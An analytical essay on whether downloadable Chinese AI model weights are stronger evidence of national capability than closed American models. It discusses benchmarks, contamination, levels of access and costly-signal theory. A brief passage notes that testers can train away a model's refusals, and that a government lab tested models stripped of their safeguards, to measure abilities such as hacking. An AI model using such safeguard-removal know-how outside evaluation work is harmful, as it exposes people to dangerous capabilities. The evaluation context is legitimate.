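# Open-weight AI releases as evidence of national capability

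## What a weight release is, and why AI claims need checking

Governments judging how advanced another country's AI is rely partly on what that country's companies say about themselves. The companies publish test scores and technical reports and talk about stronger models on the way. They also gain from looking strong, since investors, customers and officials at home read the same announcements as analysts abroad.

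For example, when the Beijing developer Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two recent models from the American company Anthropic. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, drew on Z.ai's results and also ran its own tests. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI agreed that the model was probably the best at coding that anyone could download. But on a private software test that CAISI had written, GLM-5.2 scored well below even the older Opus 4.6. This doesn't show that Z.ai lied, because the company had reported results on other tests, but it does show that a developer's chosen figures can differ widely from an outsider's. Z.ai also had a lot at stake, as its market value rose from $7 billion at its stock-market listing in January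 2026 to $65 billion in July.

CAISI could run that comparison without Z.ai's help because Z.ai had put the model itself online. Outsiders can gather less evidence about a model that stays on its maker's servers, and almost none about a model that only its maker has used. Some observers conclude that Chinese models, many of which anyone can download, are better evidence of what China can do than closed or unreleased American models are of what the United States can do.

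### Weights and benchmarks

A language model such as GPT, Claude or Kimi is essentially a large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* compares them to billions or trillions of dials, which an algorithm adjusts during training until the system can predict text and then write it. The weights hold most of what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy of them and computers large enough to run them can use the model and alter it by further training. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, while outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service or an approved host.

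Running a large open-weight model requires powerful hardware. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and CAISI needed servers with Nvidia's data-center chips to run GLM-5.2. A government can easily afford such hardware but most individuals can't, though developers also publish models small enough to run on a phone.

Politicians and companies often call such releases "open source", though the term should require more than published weights. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires developers to release the weights, the code used to prepare the training data and train the model, all the training data they can lawfully share, and a detailed description of the rest. Volunteers who tested the definition on existing systems found that a handful met it, including Pythia and OLMo, two models from research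 groups. Better-known models failed, including Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral. The main Chinese model families would also have trouble meeting it. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) lists the weights, architecture and code of four of them as open, but not the training data. Anyone who downloads a model can therefore test what it does, but must rely largely on the developer's account of how it was made.

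The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GPQA Diamond, for instance, consists of multiple-choice science questions that experts answer correctly and most other people get wrong. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real problems reported in public software projects.

A benchmark score depends on choices that the headline figure doesn't show. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10% when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. Developers also choose which benchmarks to report. DeepSeek's V4 Pro looked about two months behind the leading American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but about eight months behind on a set of tests that CAISI (2026) had fixed in advance. Scores can also be inflated by contamination, which happens when the questions in a public benchmark end up in a model's training data. The standard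 defense is a held-out test, whose questions the testers keep private so that no model can have trained on them.

### Four levels of access

Meinhardt and colleagues describe model release as a gradient, from models that only the developer can use to models that anyone can download. Four levels on this gradient matter here.

An unreleased model is one that its developer may use internally but does not offer to the public. Outsiders cannot see how it works, so they rely on the developer's statements, leaks to the press, and sometimes a finished piece of work that the developer credits to the model. In July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* named GPT 6 and Claude Opus 5 as systems that OpenAI and Anthropic were still building. A foreign government could do little with that information beyond noting the names. By December, Amazon (2026) was testing GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus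 5.5 itself. Outsiders' lack of access often ends within months, but it always applies to the newest models.

In a limited release, the developer gives access to chosen outsiders, such as business partners or a government laboratory, who may learn more about the model than the public will. To measure the full abilities of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview and of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, CAISI ran versions without the outer layer of safeguards that the public versions have. Everyone else has to trust the tester, since an official in Beijing who reads CAISI's score for Mythos Preview, for example, cannot rerun the test.

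A hosted service is open to any customer the developer accepts, through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. Customers can see what goes into the model and what comes out. This allows a good deal of measurement, and rivals routinely test models this way, as Amazon did. But the model stays on machines the tester doesn't control, and the developer can change it between tests, put filters in front of it or withdraw it. The test questions also pass through those machines, so a private test is no longer fully private after it has been run there. CAISI warned that tests of Chinese models through Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own services might give different results from tests on downloaded copies, especially on safeguards.

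An observer who downloads a model's weights can test the model directly. For GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and installed them on servers it controlled. It reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly, then ran tests of its own choosing. Z.ai did not have to agree to the tests or know about them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that nobody can recall weights after their release, so Z.ai could not have stopped the tests by withdrawing the model. A skeptic can also run a harder test on the same model a year later.

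Models move between these levels. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) dates the launch of Kimi K3 to July 16, but Moonshot at first offered it only as a service and promised the weights for July 27. Between those dates, foreign testers had no more access to K3 than to GPT or Claude.

### How the two countries came to reveal different things

The American company Meta did much to make open weights popular when it released its Llama model in 2023. Many Chinese laboratories, surprised by ChatGPT a few months earlier, built their first models on Llama. Alibaba began its Qwen series in April 2023. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up created and financed by a hedge fund, released V2 in May 2024 and V3 in late December.

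On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. The license let anyone use, change and redistribute the weights, and a technical report followed two days later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates R1's performance as comparable to that of leading closed models. As the news spread, Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, had the largest one-day loss in market value in US stock market history.

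Meinhardt and colleagues point out that close observers had been following DeepSeek's work before the surprise over R1, and that researchers already knew some of the company's methods, while the wider American discussion had missed the company altogether. V3 had been available for weeks. R1 is usually the first example given of how informative open releases can be, with some reason, since anyone who doubted the company could try the model. But the episode also suggests that only people who run the weights learn from them.

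Other Chinese developers followed. Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025, Moonshot released Kimi K2 on July 11, and Z.ai released GLM-4.5 on July 28. Even Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of China's most vocal advocates of closed models, published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June. By December 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues counted more than a dozen Chinese organizations releasing powerful models openly. On Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users vote for the better of two answers, 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories ranked above the best American open-weight model. They caution that developers can game such leaderboards. Still, gaming alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap among open models. USCC's *Two Loops* (March 2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, reported that most Chinese laboratories publish their weights and that other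 developers had built over 100,000 derivative models on Qwen.

Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes most top American models as closed, available only through a subscription or API. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* adds that American companies keep even their less advanced models closed, while China "apparently shares its best with everyone".

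Both halves of that contrast have exceptions. OpenAI released open-weight models in 2025, its first since 2019, and Google also has an open-weight family, though both companies offer their most capable systems only through services they control. Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, released the open-weight Inkling in July 2026. On December 1 Amazon released Ergo, which by Amazon's own figures leads all American open-weight models on the seven coding benchmarks the company reports. In China, Baidu kept its models closed until mid-2025, and Alibaba sold Qwen3-Max, its largest language model of that year, only as a hosted service while giving away smaller Qwen models. The word "apparently" in the Tech Policy Press article is therefore justified, because a foreign observer can't tell from a Chinese company's releases whether it has kept a better model private.

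As of December 2026, the strongest model that anyone can download is probably Chinese, while the strongest models available to the public are American and closed. In the comparison that Amazon published with Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to K3, has the best open-weight score on eight of the nine public benchmarks. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, it scores slightly higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (77.9 to 75.2), but on Terminal-Bench Science, which tests scientific work, it scores 35.7 to Fable's 70.2. Amazon ran many of these tests itself and has a model to sell, so its choice of benchmarks deserves the same suspicion as anyone else's. On Amazon's own held-out tasks, Ergo beats Kimi K3.1 Pro. The current closed American models (Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra) beat both by a wide margin, but the previous generation (GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8) scores below both.

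### Cheap talk, costly signals and verifiable disclosure

Economists have terms for the different reasons to believe an interested party. Cheap talk is a claim that takes no money or effort to make and that the listener cannot check. A costly signal is an action that convinces people because a weaker sender would lose more than it gained by taking it. Verifiable disclosure is evidence that people believe because they can check it, however easy or hard it was to provide.

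Someone selling a used car can do all of these. Saying that the engine is sound is cheap talk, at least if the buyer can't inspect it. Offering a year's warranty is a costly signal, because a seller with a bad engine would expect to lose money on repairs. Letting the buyer's mechanic take the engine apart is verifiable disclosure, even though it costs the seller almost nothing.

A company's claims about an unreleased model, with nothing else to support them, are close to cheap talk. A hosted service is a partial disclosure because customers can use the model but can't inspect its weights. There is little disagreement that published weights are verifiable disclosure about that model. It is far less clear whether publishing them is also a costly signal, because a company may have good commercial reasons to give a model away.

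Judging a country's AI capability from a model is harder than judging the model itself. Tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro establish what that model can do. To infer what China can do, an observer must also judge whether Moonshot or its Chinese rivals have anything stronger, and how much of the model's ability was developed domestically. Axios reports that Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories of industrial-scale distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. An analyst in Beijing who judges the United States by its hosted services faces a similar problem, with less to examine and more reason to suspect that the best models are unreleased. The dispute is over whether a foreign observer learns more about a country from an open release than from a closed one.

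## The case for open weights as the strongest evidence

Catherine Thorbecke, who writes about Asian technology for Bloomberg Opinion, advised readers in a September 2026 Taipei Times column to "demand proof" if Anthropic or DeepSeek asks to be trusted. Companies that use an open-weight Chinese model can get some proof by running and testing it on their own machines, while customers of a closed American service have to take more on faith. Thorbecke was asking whether businesses can safely use Chinese AI, not which country is ahead, but people who judge countries by their open models reason in much the same way.

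The argument for open weights is roughly that they set a minimum for any estimate of a country's capability. If outsiders download a Chinese model and it solves a hard set of problems on their machines, at least one Chinese company must have had a model that good by the day of the release. A Chinese laboratory may also be keeping something better private. An American company's description of an unreleased model sets no minimum, because the description may be wrong. A hosted American model does set one, but the observer has to assume more, for instance that the company served the model it named and that no other system helped with the answers.

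Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher, drew a conclusion about China as a whole from a single release, Kimi K2, in July 2025. In Interconnects' *Kimi K2 and when "DeepSeek Moments" become normal*, he called DeepSeek's R1 "more of a prequel than a one-off fluke" and argued that even well-informed people in the West needed to change their expectations. K2 mattered partly because it came from a different company, since after R1 alone an observer could still think DeepSeek was an exception. Meinhardt and colleagues also judged the country by its open models, and concluded that Chinese AI seemed to have caught up with foreign AI or even moved ahead.

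Lambert was more guarded about Claude Mythos, which nobody outside Anthropic could download. The week Anthropic announced it, he wrote in *Interconnects* of its "admittedly very strong stated abilities" and complained that the backlash against open models that followed mixed together too many unknowns. He had a side in that dispute, since he was answering people who feared an open-weight equivalent of Mythos. But "stated" was accurate, because most outsiders knew of those abilities mainly from Anthropic's own account.

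### What a download allows

Downloading the weights allows several checks that a hosted service doesn't, and it removes some of the reasons to doubt the scores.

The most basic advantage of open weights is that the model stays the same. Anyone who has the files can compute a short digital fingerprint from them, and two testers who get the same fingerprint know they are testing the same model. Customers of a hosted service can't check this, because they see only the model's name and the company decides what runs under it.

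An engineer at Moonshot explained in a July 2025 post, written in Chinese, why the company had published K2's weights. Tim Kellogg shared extracts, translated into English by ChatGPT, in *fascinating blog by a developer on K2*. The first reason was reputation, which is also a business reason. The engineer wrote that K2 would have had much less attention as a closed service, and that people might have criticized it even if it did well. The second reason was free help. Within 24 hours, outsiders had adapted K2 to MLX, Apple's software for running models on its own chips, and made a compressed version, work that Moonshot didn't have the staff to do.

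But the engineer thought it more important that openness "means higher technical standards". Users of a closed chatbot can't tell how many models it uses. The engineer had heard rumors that some large companies sort requests into hundreds of categories, send them to dozens of models, and present them all as one model. A company that publishes its weights can't rely on this, because the model also has to work for people who run it without the company's software.

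The engineer was passing on rumors about competitors and defending an employer's decision, so the post is poor evidence of what those competitors do. But the argument requires only that a company could run its service this way without customers noticing. Some hosted products do seem to combine models. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, by the Chinese technology reporter 问舟 (2026), reproduces a benchmark table that marks the scores of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 "w/ fallback", presumably because a second model sometimes answered in place of the first.

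A developer can use the same name for different models at different times, even without intending to deceive anyone. On August 12, 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that DeepSeek had released a new version of V4 Pro, at first only through an API and with no obvious announcement page. The weights followed soon after. Anyone who had downloaded V4 Pro in April still had the April model and could compare it directly with the new one.

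People who download a model can also test it without the developer's permission or knowledge. Lambert pointed out, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), that "model weights alone cannot reveal anything to their creators". In Scientific American, the computer scientist James Landay warned that users might not know whether such models "phone home" with their data. Weights are only numbers and can't send data, but the program that loads them can. The download page for Moonshot AI's latest Kimi model, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, includes instructions for one popular software library that turn on a setting allowing the developer's code to run. A careful tester reads that code first or works offline. The developer then never sees the questions, so the tester can use the same held-out test on the next model.

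Thorbecke cites the Swedish Defence Research Agency as a government body that treated DeepSeek's downloadable models differently from its online service. The agency found no technical backdoors in the models, and judged that public authorities could use them after adapting them and carrying out their own security analysis. It did not recommend DeepSeek's web service or app for government work. DeepSeek made both, but the agency could control only the downloaded version.

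People can also keep the weights and test the model again later. A tester who suspects that contamination inflated an old score can write new questions, which the model can't have trained on because they didn't exist when it was released. With a hosted service, this works only until the company updates or retires the model.

Testers can also use old files to measure how fast a country is improving, by giving the same new test to models from several years. Most of the suitable recent models are Chinese. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture at Harvard, lists the key open-weight releases since 2023. The early entries are American or French, but all nine between January 2025 and July 2026 are Chinese except OpenAI's gpt-oss.

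Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, but 问舟 reports that it uses only about 104 billion of them at a time. This design, called a mixture of experts, sends each piece of text through a small part of the model. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so K3.1 Pro needs roughly 208 billion operations per token. Anyone running the model can measure its actual speed, memory use and electricity use.

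The price of a hosted model may be far from what it costs to run. Axios reported that Kimi K3 was 40% cheaper than Claude Opus 4.8 when it launched. That alone could mean that Moonshot had built a more efficient model or was selling at a loss. Once the weights were out, others could run K3 and measure the cost themselves, though they still couldn't do this for Opus. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Moonshot AI releases weights for Kimi-K3, firing a shot across the bow* calls K3 two to three times easier to run than frontier models, but outsiders can measure only K3's side of that comparison. Efficiency matters particularly when judging China's capability, because American export controls limit its supply of advanced chips, and a model that is expensive to run is less useful to a country short of them.

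People with the weights can also train the model further and may find abilities that its developer didn't show. The American coding company Cognition built its model SWE-1.7 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Testers can train away a model's refusals, which otherwise hide what it can do in areas such as hacking. To test the closed American models, CAISI needed special versions without the usual safeguards.

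It isn't always clear who deserves the credit for abilities found this way. A skill that appears after a little extra training was probably there already, but if the training takes months and a great deal of computing power, much of the credit belongs to whoever did it. SWE-1.7 may therefore be as much evidence of capability in San Francisco as in Beijing. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a clearer case because Moonshot did the extra work itself. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with substantially more computing power spent on the last stage of training, which raised the score on an in-house coding benchmark from 55.95% to 61.2%. So the K3 weights that outsiders had held since July could probably do more than K3's own scores suggested. However, some of the gain may not have come from training, because 问舟 reports that Moonshot also replaced some of the model's internal layers.

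Finally, a company can't take back a release, so by releasing a model it accepts that anyone may look for weaknesses in it for as long as they like. After a bad result, the company can publish a better model, but it can't stop others from repeating the test on the old one.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro: from announcement to weights

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its apps and API on October 23, 2026, and promised the full weights "by Nov 4". Moonshot reported that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether a model can complete realistic tasks by typing commands into a computer. It reported 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5.

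Three days later Andreas Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, wrote that for now "open-weight" described an intention, and that nobody outside Moonshot could check its numbers. He was right on the first point but overstated the second. Any customer could already run the Terminal-Bench tasks on the hosted model. By the morning of November 5 in China, Arena, a company that ranks models by how people use them, had also ranked K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall for work as an agent, based on more than 17,500 real sessions. The weights had been out for only hours, so nearly all of those sessions must have used a hosted version.

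The weights appeared on Hugging Face on November 4. Chinese reports date both events a day later, probably because of the time difference. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the model was available for independent deployment. The release made only some of Moonshot's claims easier to check.

| Moonshot's claim | October 23: service only | November 4: weights public |
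|---|---|---|
| 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Testable through Moonshot's service | Testable on anyone's machines |
| Can take in a million tokens at once | Testable through Moonshot's service | Testable on anyone's machines |
| "3T-class" size | Moonshot's word | Countable in the files |
| Built from Kimi K3 by further training | Moonshot's word | Files comparable with K3's, but the amount of training still unverifiable |
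| 61.2% on Moonshot's own coding benchmark | Not checkable | Not checkable while the benchmark is private |
| Anyone can download the weights | A promise | True |

Maier had also noted that the announcement contained nothing about changes to the model's design. After November 4, outsiders could see from the files how Moonshot had arranged the layers. But they couldn't fully check how much hacking ability Moonshot had removed before the release, because the company hadn't published the earlier version it used for comparison.

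The release also did not make Moonshot's comparisons with American models fair. Maier points out that Moonshot took its rivals' scores from public leaderboards, other companies' reports and its own tests, and ran Kimi mostly inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. With the weights, a tester can choose different software and settings for Kimi, but still has to use the American models through their makers' services.

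The twelve days in between show why a promise of weights is weaker evidence than the weights themselves. Moonshot could have missed the date. It could also have run a stronger system on its own servers than the one it later published. Outside tests of the service would then have overstated what the release could do. There is no sign that Moonshot did this, but nobody outside the company could have ruled it out until November 4. After that, anyone with the hardware could run the same questions on both versions and compare the answers.

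License terms can also change between releases. Moonshot's K2 license required products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. Willison (2026) notes that K3 came with a different license, and K3.1 Pro has its own. Such terms make little difference to a government laboratory, but they can determine whether other companies will host the model.

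The promise still had some value as evidence. Moonshot had promised K3's weights for July 27 and released them that day, so by October observers had good reason to expect the next set on time. A company that expects outsiders to have its model within two weeks also has less to gain from inflating its scores. But a record of keeping promises is mainly evidence that the weights will come, and observers still have to wait for the results of tests on them.

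Many commentators judge a model before its weights are released. Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* on July 17, ten days before the K3 weights were due. The article relied on results from the hosted version, which had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of building web pages and had finished ahead of Opus 4.8 in a broader ranking. Those results came from outside the company and may well have been right, but on that date they were the same kind of evidence that observers had for the American models. Anyone who finds Chinese models more convincing because their weights are open should have waited until July 27 to judge K3.

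### Who can run a model of nearly three trillion parameters

Most people who can download Kimi K3.1 Pro can't run it. The model has to fit in the memory of the chips that run it, and even the best data-center chips hold only a few hundred gigabytes each. At the usual full precision of two bytes per parameter, its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 5.6 terabytes. 问舟 estimates that heavy compression, to half a byte per parameter, would reduce this to 1.4 terabytes, still far too much for a home computer with a consumer graphics card. A critic might fairly ask how useful it is to let anyone check the model when hardly anyone has the equipment to do so.

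Compressing the model to fit cheaper hardware could also mean that testers are no longer testing the same model. This may be less of a problem in practice than the full-precision figure suggests. Willison gives the size of the K3 download as 1.56 terabytes, or about four and a half bits per parameter, so Moonshot had evidently compressed the model before publishing it. Testers could run it in that form without compressing it further.

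The main reply to the critic is that people can check a model without owning the hardware to run it. Tom's Hardware notes that almost anyone with a modern rack of AI chips can run K3 and charge others to use it, with few restrictions, so a university group or a newspaper can check the model by paying an independent host for a few hours of use.

This brings back some of the weaknesses of a hosted service. The questions pass through the host's machines, and the host may compress the model further to save money or set it up badly. Moonshot publishes a Kimi Vendor Verifier for checking how outside companies run its models. But a host that also serves other companies' models has little reason to inflate Moonshot's scores in particular. If a result looks odd, the tester can try a second host, or rent a server and install the files directly. With a closed model, the tester has to go through the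 developer or a host that the developer has approved.

Governments are the most important testers for judging a country's abilities, and they can afford the computers needed to run the models, as CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 showed. CAISI has no obvious reason to flatter Chinese companies, so a high score from it is hard to dismiss as Chinese publicity. A low score might raise suspicion of bias against them, but a laboratory in Stockholm or Singapore can download the same weights and run its own test.

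## The case that weight releases are business decisions, not costly signals

*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) cites an estimate that a leading open-weight model costs around $200 million to train. The company has spent that money whether or not it publishes the weights, so the expense doesn't show that only a company sure of its abilities would release them. If it did, the release would be a costly signal and would count as evidence of capability before anyone had run the model. The cost of the release is what the company loses by publishing, and Chinese developers have explained fairly openly why they expect to gain more than they lose.

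### When a cost makes a signal believable

The standard theory of costly signaling comes from the economist Michael Spence. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), he asked how employers could tell able applicants from less able ones before hiring them. In his example, an able worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less able worker is worth 1. Education teaches them nothing useful, but an amount y of it costs the less able worker y in money and effort and the able worker half as much.

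Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less able worker who got the education would net 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the wage of 1 available without it. An able worker would net 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 and so would do better to get it. Only able workers then get the education, so the employers' belief is correct. Any threshold between 1 and 2 gives the same result.

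All this depends on the signal costing able people less, which Spence calls a critical assumption. If it cost everyone the same, however high the cost, everyone facing the same wages would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it.

Political scientists took up costly signaling because governments have reasons to bluff. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to make a threat believable. They can tie their hands, for instance by making the threat in public, so that voters will punish them if they back down. Or they can sink costs, for instance by mobilizing troops, which costs money whatever happens next. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that these differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Combining these two distinctions gives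 four mechanisms. Quek wrote about military threats, so the parallels with AI in the last column are only rough.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | Rough parallel in a weight release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Methods that rivals can study from the day of release |
| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, following through recovers some of it | Preparing software for outside users, which is wasted if the weights never appear |
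| Installment costs | Later | No | Sales lost to other hosts month after month |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only for backing down | Promising the weights by a certain date |

Quek also tested the mechanisms on 1,707 American adults, who read about one fictional country threatening another over territory. Sunk, installment and tied-hands costs made the threat more believable only when they were high, while reducible costs did so even when they were low. This gives some reason to doubt that a modest loss of sales would persuade anyone by itself, although a survey about territorial threats is a weak guide to how intelligence analysts read AI releases.

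*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applied the four mechanisms to AI. For example, a government ties its hands by publicly committing to test its models, and sinks costs by building testing facilities. The brief also discussed Anthropic, which had delayed releasing Claude until another company put out a similarly capable product. Holding the model back signaled Anthropic's willingness to avoid a rush.

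CSET's brief is about intentions. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) is too, and it applies the same four mechanisms to the question of how the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Observers can't check such a promise in advance, so they have to look for signs that the sender would lose by breaking it. A model's ability is easier to check, because anyone who downloads the model can test it on the work they want done. Spence's employers were also interested in ability, but they had to hire people before they could see them work.

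### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Two laboratories, one strong and one weak, are each deciding whether to release its model's weights. Being thought strong is worth 10 to either laboratory, in customers and investment. Releasing the weights costs the strong laboratory 6 in lost sales, because many people would have paid for its model, but costs the weak one only 2, because it had few sales to lose.

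| | Strong laboratory | Weak laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Gain if observers take any release as a sign of strength | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of releasing | 6 | 2 |
| Result without outside tests | +4 | +8 |
| Gain if outsiders test the model | 10 | 1 |
| Result with outside tests | +4 | −1 |

Without tests, both laboratories release, and the weak one gains more. Observers who took a release as a sign of strength would soon find that they were wrong. Becoming more skeptical wouldn't help them much. If they valued a release at only 5, the strong laboratory would lose 1 by releasing and the weak one would still gain 3. Whatever value they chose, releasing would be worth 4 more to the weak laboratory because it costs that laboratory 4 less, whereas Spence's theory needs the signal to cost the strong laboratory less.

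If outsiders test the models and expose the weak laboratory nine times out of ten, and exposure leaves it with nothing, its expected gain from releasing is only 1. Releasing costs 2, so the weak laboratory does not release. The strong laboratory still gains 4 and releases.

Releases are credible here because observers can test the models, not because releasing is costly. The cost does have some effect, since it deters the weak laboratory from releasing as long as testers would expose it more than eight times in ten. But if releasing cost nothing, both laboratories would release, and observers could usually still tell them apart by running the models. If the costs stayed and observers couldn't run tests, they couldn't tell the laboratories apart at all.

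Quek quotes a 1976 article in which Spence separated costly signals from "contingent contracts", where the buyer can later observe a product's quality directly and deal with the seller at that point. A weight release is closer to a contingent contract, though the testers don't have to buy anything.

### Whether strong laboratories lose more by releasing

Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, made a similar argument in March 2024, when his company's models were still closed. In an interview quoted by Kotasthane and colleagues, he said that if he had a leading model, giving it away "would very likely be irrational." He thought laggards might do it to cause disruption, since their models had no value otherwise. On this view, a release suggests, if anything, that the developer is behind.

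DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, argued nearly the opposite a few months later, in a July 2024 interview with a Chinese business publication. ChinaTalk published an English translation, *Deepseek*. The interviewer asked whether competitors would quickly copy multi-head latent attention, a method that cut the memory needed for one part of the model to 5–13% of the usual amount. Liang replied that any advantage from secrecy was temporary, and that DeepSeek's protection was its team, which learned from the work and could do it again. "Open source, publishing papers, in fact, do not cost us anything," he said.

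If he was right, DeepSeek's releases could not have been costly signals, because DeepSeek lost nothing by making them. But his reasoning also suggests the best argument for the other side. A team that can keep inventing loses little when rivals copy its latest idea, while a laboratory that got lucky once might lose its only advantage. Strong laboratories would then lose less by releasing than weak ones, which is what Spence's theory requires.

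It's hard to treat DeepSeek's releases as evidence of its capability, because it could afford them for another reason. A hedge fund paid for its work. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had no short-term plans to raise money and said that selling cloud services wasn't the main goal. A mediocre laboratory with a rich owner could also afford to give its models away.

The pattern of releases doesn't settle which founder was right. Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max closed and gave away smaller models, which fits Yang's argument about companies with a valuable flagship. Yet Moonshot itself later published K3, which competed with the best American models on some tests. An observer who knows only that a company has released a model can't tell whether the company is strong and unworried about copying, or weak with little to lose.

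### What Moonshot gives up, and what it keeps

Lost sales are the most obvious cost of a release, because other companies can then host the model and undercut its developer. Moonshot has limited this loss in two ways.

One is timing. Moonshot had eleven days of exclusive sales before it published K3's weights, at the moment when interest was highest.

The other is K3's license. Any business that sells access to hosted models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates have had more than $20 million in revenue over any twelve months. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, calls this threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. K2's license had no such clause, so Moonshot tightened its terms as its models became more valuable.

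Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven companies offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day the weights appeared. Most matched Moonshot's price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens rather than undercutting it, though first-day prices may not last.

Moonshot can publish a model for anyone to examine and may still earn money when its competitors host it. *消息称月之暗面瞄准今年年底 20 亿美元年化收入* (杨, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Moonshot was negotiating a 30% share of revenue with Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The American data company Databricks also offers Kimi models, under terms that call them "proprietary" and forbid customers to use them to build competing models.

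This matters for the costly-signal argument because a laboratory with a good license gives up less when it releases a model. The clause reduces what Moonshot gives up without making K3 harder to check, since a university or government laboratory that runs the model for its own tests isn't selling access to it.

Copying also hurts Chinese laboratories, but they benefit from it too. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, compared them to a study group, with each building on the others' public releases. He also said that they "cannot win on a closed-source basis, so they share". A company in that position doesn't have to be unusually confident to release a model, because it may expect to gain more by learning from its rivals than by keeping its own methods secret.

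A model loses much of its commercial value once a better one appears, so releasing its weights is a smaller commitment than the irreversibility suggests. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro only three months after K3. K3 will remain available for tests indefinitely, but Moonshot has given up a product it expected to replace soon.

Another common argument is that American chip controls leave Chinese companies with less to lose by releasing weights. A company without enough chips to serve its customers loses nothing when others serve them. Kotasthane and colleagues reject this as the main explanation, because Chinese cloud companies have spare capacity and Alibaba, which has the most computing power, also releases the most models. Alibaba's example doesn't settle the question, because the company rents computers to people who use its free models and would have a reason to release them even if chips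 were plentiful. A shortage could still matter to a company like Moonshot that has no large cloud business.

### What releases earn

Alibaba's reasons are the easiest to see. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that open models create demand for AI and for the computing power to run it. In the September 2025 quarter, the company's cloud revenue rose 34% from a year earlier, and its AI-related revenue at least doubled. Kotasthane and colleagues attribute much of this growth to developers who build on free Qwen models and pay Alibaba to run them. Developers can also run Qwen on other clouds, so it's hard to say how much of the growth came from the releases.

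Tsai said that companies that only make models, unlike companies such as Alibaba, struggle to earn money from open releases. Recent revenue at Moonshot, which only makes models, suggests that this difficulty is a weaker objection to the business explanation than it once seemed. *Kimi估值升至315亿美元 ARR突破3亿美元 API收入增长400%* (李, 2026) reports that Moonshot's annual recurring revenue, an estimate of yearly sales based on current business, passed $300 million in mid-June. More than 70% of its revenue came from selling API access to its models. 杨 relays a Bloomberg report that the annual figure passed $1 billion in August, after K3's weights had come out, and that Moonshot was aiming for $2 billion by the end of the year.

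These figures come from people who knew what Moonshot told investors while raising money, so they deserve some suspicion. They also don't show how much of the growth came from open weights, because customers might have paid for K3 even if it had stayed closed. But if the figures are roughly right, publishing the weights did not destroy Moonshot's sales.

Yang had changed his position by then. In an August 2025 interview, after the release of K2, he said that Moonshot's openness was partly a belief about technology and partly a market strategy. He didn't think it improved the underlying model, so he was less optimistic than the Moonshot engineer about free outside help. The value of openness was in finding customers. A start-up making a legal assistant, for example, could train a version of K2 that worked very well for lawyers, without Moonshot having to build it.

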